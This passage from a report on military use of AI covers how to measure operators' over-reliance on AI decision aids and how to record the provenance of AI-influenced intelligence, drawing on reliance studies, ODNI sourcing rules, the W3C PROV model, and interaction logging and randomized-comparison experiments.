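A direct measure of automation bias needs an estimate of how much reliance the evidence warrants. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates this using an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the details of the case, and chooses the answer with the better expected result. A person over-relies if, when their first answer differs from the AI's, they choose the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

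The method also divides a person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an operator and a system disagree about 100 vehicles. The system is right in 90 per cent of the 60 clear images but only 25 per cent of the 40 blurred ones.

| Strategy | Times the system is followed | Expected right answers |
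|---|---|---|
| Follow it on clear images only (ideal) | 60 | 84 |
| Follow it on clear images and half the blurred ones | 80 | 74 |
| Follow it every time | 100 | 64 |
| Follow it in 60 cases picked at random | 60 | 53 |

The operator in the last row follows the system exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, but does worse than someone who always defers. A warning to trust the system less would not help this operator, who needs to learn that it fails on blurred images.

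Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

The method works best with many similar cases. If every case is different, researchers must either group cases roughly or treat the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have predicted them. The second option sets the standard too high, much as hindsight does when people review a failed strike.

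Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure the person's contribution as the share of the uncertainty about their action that remains once the system's output is known. An earlier paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), applied the idea to a person and a weapon's software that both classify possible targets. If the software labels half of the objects as targets and the person agrees with 90 per cent of its target labels and 90 per cent of its non-target labels, the person's contribution is about 47 per cent.

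This share measures what the person adds to the system, not whether the system influenced them. An operator who copies 90 per cent of the labels gets the same score as one who judges every object alone and agrees with 90 per cent of the labels. Douer and Meyer also found in experiments that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so contributed more to the outcome than they should have.

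### Does asking for a first answer change behaviour?

Most of these measures require a first answer, but asking for one may change the behaviour being measured. People who have committed to an answer may defend it or think harder about the case. Asking for a first answer is a mild form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice and which Raees and Papangelis list among the methods that improved reliance. Experiments with a first answer may therefore underestimate over-reliance among operators who see the system's label as soon as they open an image.

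Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the software's prediction at once, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy. Guo and colleagues argue that this conclusion should be re-examined because the results an ideal decision-maker could have achieved differed between the groups.

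### Too few errors to count

Wrong advice is common in experiments because researchers deliberately include it. The AI that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Reluctance to follow the AI's advice reduces the accuracy of participants' decisions only slightly in the experiment, but would reduce it much more with the same system in normal use.

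A system that is right 95 per cent of the time would give an operator about 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000. If the operator's own first answer was right in 40 of those cases and they kept it in 30 of the 40, their relative self-reliance would be 0.75, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.60 to 0.86. Collecting even this much evidence on one person would take about 17 shifts at 60 recommendations a shift.

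Very small samples are also a problem for signal detection because they can produce rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to each count, so an operator who catches three errors out of three gets a rate of 0.875 instead of 1. Armed forces could get more data by planting errors in exercises, but operators who notice many errors will reasonably trust the system less than they would on duty.

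### When nobody learns the right answer

Researchers can calculate weight of advice and the rate of switching without ground truth, but these measures show only how much the advice influenced decisions. To judge whether that influence helped, they need to know the right answer, which in war they may learn months later or never. Whether they learn it often depends on the decision itself. Staff may be able to watch a site they left alone and discover what it was, but after a strike there may be little left to examine.

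Courts have the same problem, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment partly solves it. In this invented example, 200 sites are randomly split into two groups of 100, and staff assess one group with the system and the other without it. Each group should contain about the same unknown number of civilian sites, N.

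| | With the system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Military sites staff wrongly left alone | 10 | 15 |
| Civilian sites staff rightly left alone | 50 | 45 |
| Civilian sites staff wrongly chose as targets | N − 50 | N − 45 |
| Total errors | N − 40 | N − 30 |

The total in each column is unknown, but the system prevented ten errors whatever N is. Analysts can also give more weight to attacks on civilian sites and still calculate the difference. For the method to work, staff must follow up equally well in both groups on the sites they left alone, and the groups must be large enough to keep chance differences small. In the court experiment, the method showed that the recommendations had not significantly improved the judge's decisions.

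Commanders may refuse to withhold a useful system at random during a war. They could still run the comparison in exercises, or on archived cases whose answers are now known.

### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, although asking operators whether they trust a system is much easier than running any of these tests. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 0.30 to 0.39, but average trust barely changed, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale.

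People may trust a system simply because it usually agrees with them, in which case it has changed few of their decisions. Others distrust a system but follow it because of a quota or an order. Questionnaires therefore can't establish that a pattern of decisions exists, but they can help explain one, for example by showing whether operators who accept wrong advice overestimate the system's accuracy.

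## How is the origin of information recorded in military decisions?

Intelligence analysts recorded where their information came from long before they used AI. A commander who reads that a site holds missile launchers usually can't repeat the analysis, but can judge the claim better knowing whether it is based on yesterday's satellite image or last year's rumour.

### Citations and grades before AI

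Many armed forces give each report two grades. In the system NATO countries use, a letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information. The grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on false information. If an informant who is usually right repeats a doubtful claim, the report is graded B4. A 1 means that other sources have confirmed the information. An F or a 6 means that there is no basis for a rating, which would be the right grade for a new AI model without a tested record.

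The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asks for written descriptions instead. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgement depends on one. The endnote identifies who produced the information and when, and lets a reader find the original. Analysts also describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its motives, possible deception or the age of the information.

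ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) adds that analysts should separate the intelligence they received from their own assumptions and judgements. In the earlier example of the concealed vehicles, "the image shows six long vehicles" is information, and "the vehicles are missile launchers" is a judgement. When software prints "missile launcher" on the image, readers can easily mistake that judgement for information.

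These rules have gaps that matter in war. They apply only to the product types that agencies designate, so an agency could leave out a target database or a ranked list of sites. In urgent military operations, analysts may also send a report without full sourcing, but they must reissue it with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. In a campaign as long as the 38-day one in Iran, a report from the first day could lack full sources until day 31.

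### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when several reports repeat one observation and so appear to confirm it. Suppose an informant tells an allied agency that there are launchers at a site. The agency sends a report to Washington, an analyst there repeats the claim in a weekly summary, and someone copies it from the summary into a database. Another analyst now finds three documents with different authors and dates that all agree, although they all rely on the same informant.

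This analyst initially sees a 25 per cent chance that launchers are present. A report of this kind is, say, three times as likely if launchers are there as if they are not. One report raises the probability to 50 per cent, and three unrelated reports would raise it to 90 per cent. But these three reports share a single independent origin, meaning an observation that does not derive from another already counted, so the probability should still be 50 per cent.

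Under ODNI's sourcing rules, analysts should cite the most original source available in a usable form, which in this case is the allied agency's report. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. Analysts may still be unable to tell whether reports come from the same informant, because agencies hide their informants' identities and may describe the same person in different ways.

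Analysts can also be too quick to suspect circular reporting. If the three reports came from separate observers, an analyst who counted them as one would leave the estimate at 50 per cent when the evidence justified 90.

### The W3C PROV model

Software can keep track of these connections if every system describes them in the same way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a common model called PROV in 2013. It has three basic elements:

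- An entity is a thing whose origin matters, such as an image, a label, a report or an entry on a target list.
- An activity is something that happens to entities or produces them, such as classifying an image or drafting a report.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

Relations connect these elements. For the concealed vehicles, a simple record would contain six statements.

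1. The classification *used* the satellite frame.
2. The label "missile launcher" *was generated by* the classification.
3. The label *was derived from* the frame.
4. The drafting *used* the label and an intercepted call.
5. The target entry *was generated by* the drafting.
6. The target entry *was derived from* the label and the call.

Further relations connect the classification to the model that performed it, and the drafting to the analyst. Every relation points back in time, so a reviewer can start at the target entry and follow the links to the original frame. Together, the relations form a provenance graph, a diagram or data structure that links a decision to its sources, processing steps and responsible people. Circular reporting appears in the graph as several paths leading to the same entity.

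In PROV, "used" and "was derived from" are different relations. An analyst may open ten reports but base a paragraph on only two of them. Software can easily log that the analyst opened all ten, but someone has to judge which two shaped the paragraph. Under PROV, a program cannot infer that the paragraph was derived from a report just because the drafting used that report and generated the paragraph.

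A graph also can't prove that two sources provide independent evidence. If two satellites photograph the same inflatable decoy, the graph will correctly show two origins, even though both images lead to the same mistake.

### From data to decisions

Provenance records have mostly described data, often so that other scientists could repeat an analysis. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed extending them to decisions and their effects. Such a record covers the data behind a decision, the systems and organisations that handled the data, the decision itself and its effects. For the concealed vehicles, it would continue past the target entry to the commander's approval, the strike and the damage assessment. That assessment might then enter the database that the system uses for its next recommendation.

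A complete record of where information came from would let staff trace a decision back to its sources. They could also find every decision that relied on a particular source, such as a sensor that turns out to be faulty. The record would also help investigators establish who was responsible for what. After Minab, it would have let the US military list every other target entry that relied on equally old images.

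Singh and colleagues also suggest that software could act on the record while running, for example by screening out data past an expiry date. An automatic block would have been harder to ignore than the warnings that commanders reportedly overrode before Minab. But a strict expiry date would also remove many entries that are still correct. For example, a bunker that was there in 2015 is probably still there.

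Singh and colleagues set out a concept rather than a finished system. They acknowledge that provenance will not solve every accountability problem, and they see the greatest difficulty where data crosses from one program or organisation to another, because that is usually where people lose track of it.

### A prototype that explains its own record

Australian and US defence researchers built a prototype for one narrow task. Steven Wark and three co-workers describe it in a workshop collection from Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018), *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*. The operator supervises more than a dozen autonomous vehicles through an experimental command system named AIM. One changed piece of information can affect the map, the limits on each vehicle and the available options, so operators can find it hard to work out why the system has suddenly suggested something new. The prototype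 deals with changes that follow from an updated intelligence report.

1. A component connected to AIM's central message hub listens to the other components and records their actions as PROV entities, activities and agents.
2. Someone updates the intelligence report, and AIM suggests that the operator reassess the task of one air vehicle.
3. The software starts from that suggestion and follows the PROV relations back through everything that influenced it.
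4. It arranges the results as a story, with background first and several levels of detail.
5. An animated presenter tells the story while the screen shows a timeline and marks the places involved on a map.

The software builds each story from the links it has recorded, so nobody has to write an explanation for each situation in advance. It also shortens the story according to its estimates of what the operator already knows and how busy they are. That should prevent overload, but the busiest operators could see the least evidence. Wark's team reported no test with operators, so we don't know whether the stories lead to better decisions or only to more confidence in AIM.

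*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) uses the same basic idea to explain decisions about credit cards and school places. The sentences were built with conventional language-generation software instead of generative AI, which can produce untrue statements. Developers needed as little as two hours for each sentence. That is manageable for a letter to parents, but a command system that supports hundreds of kinds of decision would need far more sentences.

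### What the record must hold when AI is involved

A citation that gives only the name of an AI tool is of little use, because the tool's answers can change with its version, its settings or the question. In December 2024, ODNI updated its citation standard for open-source and commercial information, telling analysts for the first time how to cite AI. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers both classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research's guide to the standard compares an AI tool to a human source, likening its training data to the source's access to information and its accuracy rate to the source's past reliability.

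The table applies this to the concealed vehicles. The entries are invented.

| What to record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Vehicle classifier 4.2 | Staff can't find the outputs of a version that later proves faulty |
| Inputs | Frame 311 and two numbered reports | Nobody can check the label or detect a shared origin |
| Prompt | "Explain why this is a launch site" | The answer to a leading question looks neutral |
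| Output | The model's full original text | Staff can't separate the model's errors from later ones |
| Confidence | 0.82 for "launcher", 0.15 for "truck" | A narrow call looks like a certain one |
| Data age | Image taken in March, report written in June | An old observation looks new |
| Human edits | Analyst deleted "possibly" at 09:40 | Nobody knows who removed the doubt |

A model's version number helps only if people can use it to find information about that version. ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires intelligence agencies to enter each of their models in a central registry, which could also hold test results for each version. Rules on prompts are weaker. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) asks agencies only to consider what documentation is appropriate, and only for prompts designed to return information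 about US persons. The record also needs a copy of the original output, because a language model may produce a different output from the same prompt.

Confidence scores need particular care because an analyst might turn the score of 0.82 into "very likely a launcher", since "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95 per cent on ODNI's scale for analysts. But a model's score is a probability only if tests on similar images show that the model is right about 82 per cent of the time when it gives that score. The score also differs from an analyst's confidence, which ODNI treats as a view of how good the evidence and reasoning are, because a model can give a high score to a poor image.

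Recording the age of data requires two dates, one for the source and one for the information in it. ODNI already calls for a description when the information is much older than the source, which is common with AI summaries. A paragraph that a model wrote this morning may describe a building as it looked seven years ago.

Rogers and Crisan (2023), in *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work*, count an output as traceable only if people can tell what it is, how and when it was produced, and how it has changed since. Software can log most of this automatically, but if an analyst deletes the word "possibly" from a sentence, only the analyst knows why. They may have checked a second image, or thought the sentence read better without the word.

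### Where the record fails

Summaries written by a language model are hard to trace to their sources. A system can log that it gave the model twelve reports, but it usually can't establish which of them produced a particular sentence, and asking the model may yield a plausible but wrong answer. If the record lists all twelve reports as sources, a claim from one informant appears to have twelve sources, and if it lists none, the reader can't check anything. Asking the model to quote a passage for each claim narrows the search, but a person still has to read the passage to confirm that it supports the claim.

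A link can also lead to a real report that doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The report may mention vehicles where the summary has launchers, or describe a different site nearby. ODNI's rule that a source's relevance should be apparent to anyone who consults it is sensible, but it only helps if someone consults the source. If each citation has a 95 per cent chance of supporting its sentence, and the errors are unrelated, a summary with ten citations has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

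When an analyst pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a report, the document history may list the analyst as the author and leave no record of the AI. Something close to this seems to have happened with the false report about the Chinese ship. If such a report enters a database, another model may retrieve it and cite it as human intelligence. This is circular reporting that starts with an AI's mistake, and it can spread much faster than it would through weekly summaries.

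Commercial data can lose its origins in a similar way. A company may collect social media posts, add estimated locations and sell the result as a single feed. According to Pangea Research, ODNI's 2024 standard requires citations of such data to identify the original owner and any changes the provider made. Analysts can include these details only if the provider discloses them.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the people who most need the sources may not be allowed to see them. If an AI could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, ODNI requires agencies by default to classify its output at the highest level of that data. Staff can set another level where guidance permits. A summary of commercial images could therefore start out as top secret. To share it with a front-line unit or an ally, staff would have to make a downgraded copy, and they may have to remove sources from it.

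ODNI's sourcing rules offer a partial solution. The intelligence agencies have an unclassified identifier for documents, which can stay in a downgraded copy after all other information about the source is removed. Two units could then see that they are relying on the same document without learning what it contains. They still couldn't tell whether two different documents came from the same informant.

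Records also break where systems from different suppliers meet. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by engineers at the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, calls it highly challenging to make such layered systems transparent, because users need to understand each layer and how the layers combine. A shared model such as PROV gives suppliers a common format, but they must also agree on names. If one system calls an image "Frame 311" and the next calls it "Image 42", the graph will show two sources instead of one. A common format would not have helped at Minab unless someone had also connected the analyst's system to the target database.

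US law partly addresses this problem. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 50, §3334m*, intelligence policies must include documentation rules for third-party AI tools and ways to track linked systems when a model changes. ODNI requires agencies to keep AI inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives suppliers and agencies wide discretion to decide that tracing isn't practicable.

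### Labels for AI-generated intelligence

A label is the simplest kind of provenance record. ODNI's 2025 directive requires agencies to inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The directive is on ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, but the list has a note that intelligence policies are under review.

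The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite imagery for the US military. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as its director, told a conference that the agency puts a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around every AI-generated product. Breaking Defense reported that these products are made without human involvement, and that Whitworth believed the agency was the first in the US intelligence community to use such a label routinely.

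That label is clear because the products it covers are entirely automatic. Mixed products are harder to label. If a model discards 9,000 of 10,000 images and an analyst writes a report on the rest without further help, the model has greatly influenced what the report covers but not how it is worded. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as substantial influence.

The directive governs the intelligence agencies, not every headquarters that uses AI, so it is unclear whether its labelling rule covered the report about the Chinese ship, which came from Special Operations Command. Most of the directive, including the labelling rule, does not apply to free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else and in line with other rules. This exemption might cover an analyst who used a public chatbot to summarise news reports, but not one who broke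 the rules by putting classified material into it.

Even a correct label doesn't show how reliable the product is. Some readers may overlook the label once it appears on most of what they receive. Others may discount good intelligence because a machine produced it, as the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment may have done. A label that links to the model's tested accuracy and the original image would help readers decide how much weight to give the product.

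## How can a record of sources show how far a system influenced a decision?

A reviewer can use a provenance graph to trace a target entry back to the original image, but the graph doesn't show whether the operator looked at that image. Researchers can find out by logging what people open before they accept a recommendation. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology did this in a series of experiments that used a simulated spacecraft instead of a military task.

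### Counting what people check

Participants supervised the spacecraft's life-support system while an automated aid announced faults and diagnosed them. The readings that could confirm or refute a diagnosis, such as tank levels and gas flows, stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then appeared for ten seconds. The computer could therefore log every reading a participant opened between the alarm and the repair order. The researchers decided in advance which readings mattered for each fault and calculated the share of these that each participant opened.

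In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey measured the share of relevant readings that 23 engineering students opened, which averaged 60 per cent. The aid diagnosed nine faults correctly, but its last diagnosis was false, and 74 per cent of the students accepted it. Those students had opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings during the nine earlier faults, compared with 89 per cent for the students who caught the false diagnosis.

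If such a measure proved reliable, an armed force could use logs from normal work to identify people at risk before the system made a serious error. But the study was small, and the students who checked more may also have understood the simulation better, so it doesn't establish that more checking would have prevented the others' mistakes.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes another 2008 experiment, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, with much the same task. Only 21 per cent of participants accepted the false diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked it fully, and people who had never experienced a failure of the aid checked less. Because such similar experiments produced error rates of 21 and 74 per cent, neither figure reliably predicts how often operators of another system would be misled.

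Logs can also help explain omission errors. In the study with 23 students, the aid gave no alarm for two faults. Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings students opened while the aid indicated no fault. Half the group had experienced missed alarms in training, and they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the rest. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of the students with this experience overlooked the fault, compared with 80 per cent of the others.

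However, the students who had learned to watch for missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. An analyst might likewise search carefully for vehicles that the software has missed but accept its labels for the vehicles it finds. A single score for how thoroughly the analyst checks the system would not show this difference.

### Opening the evidence and missing what it shows

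In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 42 engineering students worked with an aid and 14 without one. The aided students opened 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed. The aid was right 18 times in a row, then gave a false diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Eleven of those who accepted it had opened every reading needed to show it was false.

The time students spent on each reading was more informative. Those who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who accepted the false diagnosis spent the same time as usual.

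Total decision time was a less reliable sign of who would be misled. One version of the aid carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students with this version confirmed it in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for students who had to do the repair themselves. Yet only 5 of the 14 students with this version accepted the false diagnosis, compared with 6 of 14 and 7 of 14 with the other two versions. These groups are too small to rule out a real difference in how often students were misled.

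In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had shown. The table compares the results with those of the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Accepted the false diagnosis | Share of those who had opened everything they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | About 20% |
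| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 43% of 42 | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 12.5% of 88 | 45% |

In the second experiment, five students opened everything and still accepted the false diagnosis. Four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. A nitrogen flow had been much lower than normal, but three of the four remembered it as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it.

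Manzey and colleagues attribute these errors to "looking but not seeing". Poor memory in general probably doesn't explain them, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings. But the three students could have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it to match the diagnosis they had just accepted.

The aid gave some students a false diagnosis early in the session, and their trust in it fell sharply. Their trust ratings returned to about the starting level after a series of correct diagnoses, but the logs showed that they still checked more than students who had not received a false diagnosis, opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings compared with 92 per cent.

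A falling checking rate does not always mean complacency. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, and continued to open nearly all of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues consider this more efficient checking. An analyst who has learned that one infrared frame separates trucks from launchers may likewise need to open only that frame. To score that analyst fairly, someone has to decide which evidence each decision requires. The researchers could do this because their spacecraft had only nine possible faults, but it would be much harder for a target file.

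### Eye movements and interaction logs

Eye trackers measure where people look within an image, which a log of opened files can't show. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) describes a pilot study of radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without boxes that software had drawn around suspicious areas. The researchers measured how soon each radiologist looked at a lesion, how long they looked at it and how much of the lungs they viewed. All three measures changed when the boxes appeared, and differences between radiologists suggested that some relied on the software more than others.

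The same paper summarises a study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers of mammograms looked longer at the lesions, covered less of the breast and were more accurate when they had AI support. A narrower search is therefore not necessarily worse, at least while the software marks the right places. If the software leaves a missile launcher unmarked, an analyst who searches less of the image may make an omission error. Researchers could test for this by including some images in which the software has missed a known target.

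Even an eye tracker can't establish that a person noticed what they looked at. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which pilots looked at the display of their flight management system's mode but still acted as if the system were in another mode.

Outside the laboratory, clicks are easier to log than eye movements. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a program for checking claims in news articles. The program records 25 types of event with their times, including searches, sorting of data and final verdicts. Users also rank the tools they found helpful, so researchers can compare those rankings with what users opened.

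Chatbot logs suggest that most users rarely check sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users of every system tested hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's users did so most often, hovering about 22 per cent of the time and clicking about 12 per cent. A low rate does not by itself indicate over-reliance, because some users may already know enough to judge the answer or may not care much if it is wrong.

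Whether people check more when the AI is wrong matters more than how often they check overall. An operator who checks a fifth of all recommendations, but chooses the doubtful ones, may catch more errors than one who checks half of them at random. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. When the display showed uncertainty for separate relations within an answer, participants clicked on links in about 20 per cent of cases when the answer was wrong and 12 per cent when it was right. Without a display of uncertainty, their checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. An armed force could make the same comparison in exercises with planted errors.

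### Tracing AI text into a report

Much staff work ends in a written report, so another approach is to measure how much of the text came from an AI. The text editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) logs each suggestion a writer accepts and the words inserted, and uses this log to estimate the share of AI text in the final draft. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) tracks individual words, linking each change to the writer's request, the passage concerned, and the text before and after. Asking writers later is unreliable because people misremember which ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they have worked closely with an AI.

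The finished text is not a good substitute either. *Humanly* (2026) points out that AI-writing detectors can't distinguish a human draft that an AI polished from an AI draft that a human edited.

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) tested a method that estimates the human share of a text from how well the writer's prompt predicts it. The same articles averaged 85 per cent human or 15 per cent human, depending only on which prompt was on record. The estimated human share also rose when a prompt contained a few meaningless random codes and told the model to copy them into the text.

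One problem is that different histories can leave the same transcript. Suppose a detailed prompt accounts for 80 per cent of the ideas in a report. An analyst who wrote the prompt contributed 80 per cent of the ideas, while one who pasted it from another chatbot contributed none. A method that uses only the transcript has to give both cases the same score. The best compromise is 40 per cent, which is wrong by 40 points either way. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that any such method must, in the worst case, be wrong by half of the contribution in question.

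A record of sources would show a system's influence on a decision better if it tracked where each important claim first appeared and what evidence the analyst opened before accepting it, rather than how many words the AI wrote. An analyst who reads a chatbot's conclusion about a ship's cargo and retypes it in their own words produces a report with no AI text, although its main claim came from an AI. Another analyst who studies the manifest, reaches a conclusion and asks a model to tidy the English may produce a report that is mostly AI text. Even a perfect word count would wrongly show more AI influence in the second report than in the first.

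### A worked provenance graph

In an illustrative case, an operator has to decide whether to approve a compound as a target. The file contains an AI summary of a database entry, the entry itself, an AI label on an old satellite image, and new drone video. The provenance graph shows that the analyst who wrote the database entry relied on the same old image.

| Item in the file | Produced by | Path back to its origin |
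|---|---|---|
| Summary | Language model | Database entry, then old image |
| Database entry | Analyst | Old image |
| Label "military depot" | Recognition model | Old image |
| Drone video | Drone camera | None needed, because it is an original observation |

The log shows that the operator read the whole file but opened only one original source, the drone video. Reviewers could calculate several possible measures from the graph and the log, but none is an agreed standard.

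| Possible measure | Result | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | 2 for 4 items | Whether either origin is reliable |
| Items that are AI outputs | 2 of 4 | Whether they affected the decision |
| Items undermined if the old image is removed | 3 of 4 | Whether those items are false |
| Items the operator checked at their origin | 1 of 4 | Whether the operator chose the most useful one |

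Counting origins reveals circular reporting, because three of the four items identify the compound as a depot but all three depend on one image. If that image turns out to show a different compound, the target could still be a depot, but the only evidence left in the file would be whatever the video shows.

The checking rate of one in four depends on what reviewers count. The operator opened one of the two independent origins, so counting origins would give a rate of one in two. If the operator had also opened the old image, the rate by items would have risen to four in four with a single click. But the operator might still not have compared the summary with the database entry, and so could have missed a mistake the language model had introduced.

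A higher rate can also reflect a worse check. An operator who opened the old image but skipped the video would score three in four without learning how the compound looks today. The operator who watched only the video would score lower but would have seen the more important evidence. Reviewers could give more weight to recent sources, or to sources that might change the decision, but they would have to justify the weights.

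### Why a trace shows a route and not an effect

The graph and the log show how information reached the operator, but not whether the operator would have decided differently without it. Suppose two operators approve the compound after opening the same items in the same order. The first recognises military vehicles in the video and would have approved the target without the AI's help. The second finds the video unclear and approves because of the summary. The AI changed only the second operator's decision, but their traces are identical.

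The decision provenance that Singh and colleagues propose also can't show what would have happened without one of the sources.

Staff can sometimes find out how far a source influenced the software's output by running the software again without that source. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a ledger for urban AI projects that links residents' contributions to changes in a system. Each change comes with a test that anyone with access can run on the versions before and after it. A military staff could similarly remove the old image, and everything derived from it, from the model's inputs and generate the summary again. They would need several runs with and without the image, because the model's output can vary.

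This would measure the image's effect on the summary, but not the summary's effect on the operator. Staff can't test the same operator twice on one file, because the operator will remember the first version. But they can use a with-or-without design, like the one in the court experiment.

### Withholding the aid at random

In another illustrative case, staff assess 400 similar target files. A computer randomly selects 200 for which they can use the AI system, and they assess the other 200 without it. They approve 40 per cent of the files without the system and 65 per cent with it. The system's estimated effect is therefore 25 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 34 points. With only 30 files in each group, the interval would run from about 0 to 50 points, which would be too wide to be of much use.

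As in the court experiment, this is a net effect. Approval rates of 40 and 65 per cent would result if, in every 100 files, the system caused 25 approvals and prevented none, or if it caused 60 and prevented 35. The system therefore changed between 25 and 95 per cent of the decisions. If staff without the aid had been rejecting valid targets, most of the additional approvals could have been correct.

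Traces are more useful when combined with this design, because they can show where the effect is concentrated. Suppose reviewers group the same 400 files by the number of independent origins behind each one.

| Files | Approved without the system | Approved with the system | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent origin (half of the files) | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Several independent origins (the other half) | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
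| All files | 40% | 65% | 25 points |

In this example, the system has the most influence where there is the least independent evidence. That would be a warning sign, since staff may be treating a label and a summary of the same image as separate confirmation. The pattern could also be justified, for example if the model reads difficult images better than people do. To tell which is the case, reviewers would need ground truth for at least some of the files.

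Reviewers should group the files by the sources that existed before the computer selected which files would receive the aid. If they grouped them by the sources operators opened afterwards, the aid could affect which group a file fell into, and the comparison would no longer be random.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned students to work with or without an aid and logged which readings they opened. When the aid gave false advice, 18 of the 42 students with the aid misdiagnosed the fault, compared with 1 of the 14 without it. The false advice raised the error rate from 7 to 43 per cent, an effect of 36 percentage points (95 per cent interval roughly 8 to 52). The aid therefore caused most of these errors, and the logs show that failure to open the readings explains only some of them.

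The same experiment shows why the aid could still be worth having. Students given correct advice diagnosed almost every fault correctly, while those without an aid diagnosed about 91 per cent correctly. If correct advice raises accuracy by 9 percentage points and false advice lowers it by 36, the aid reduces total errors as long as fewer than one in five of its diagnoses are false. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that people's behaviour does not change with the aid's reliability. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly in a headquarters.

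### Why people who check are a misleading comparison

Commanders who won't withhold a system at random could instead use existing logs to compare operators who opened the raw data with those who did not. But operators who choose to open the data may differ from the rest in other ways.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could check a chatbot's answers to six questions against other sources. The two most common patterns were checking all six answers (82 people) and checking none (63 people), which suggests that checking was largely a personal habit. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted an AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less (correlation of −0.29) and follow the AI's advice more (correlation of 0.43).

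These differences could make checking look effective even if it had no effect. Suppose 200 operators receive wrong advice. Half trust the system, half are sceptical, and opening the raw data changes no one's decision.

| Operators | Opened the raw data | Accepted after opening it | Accepted without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trusting | 20 | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| 100 sceptical | 80 | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
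| All 200 | 100 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Operators who opened the data accepted wrong advice 40 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those who did not. The entire difference arises because sceptical operators open the data more often, so an investigator who looked only at the bottom row might wrongly conclude that opening the data prevents a large share of errors.

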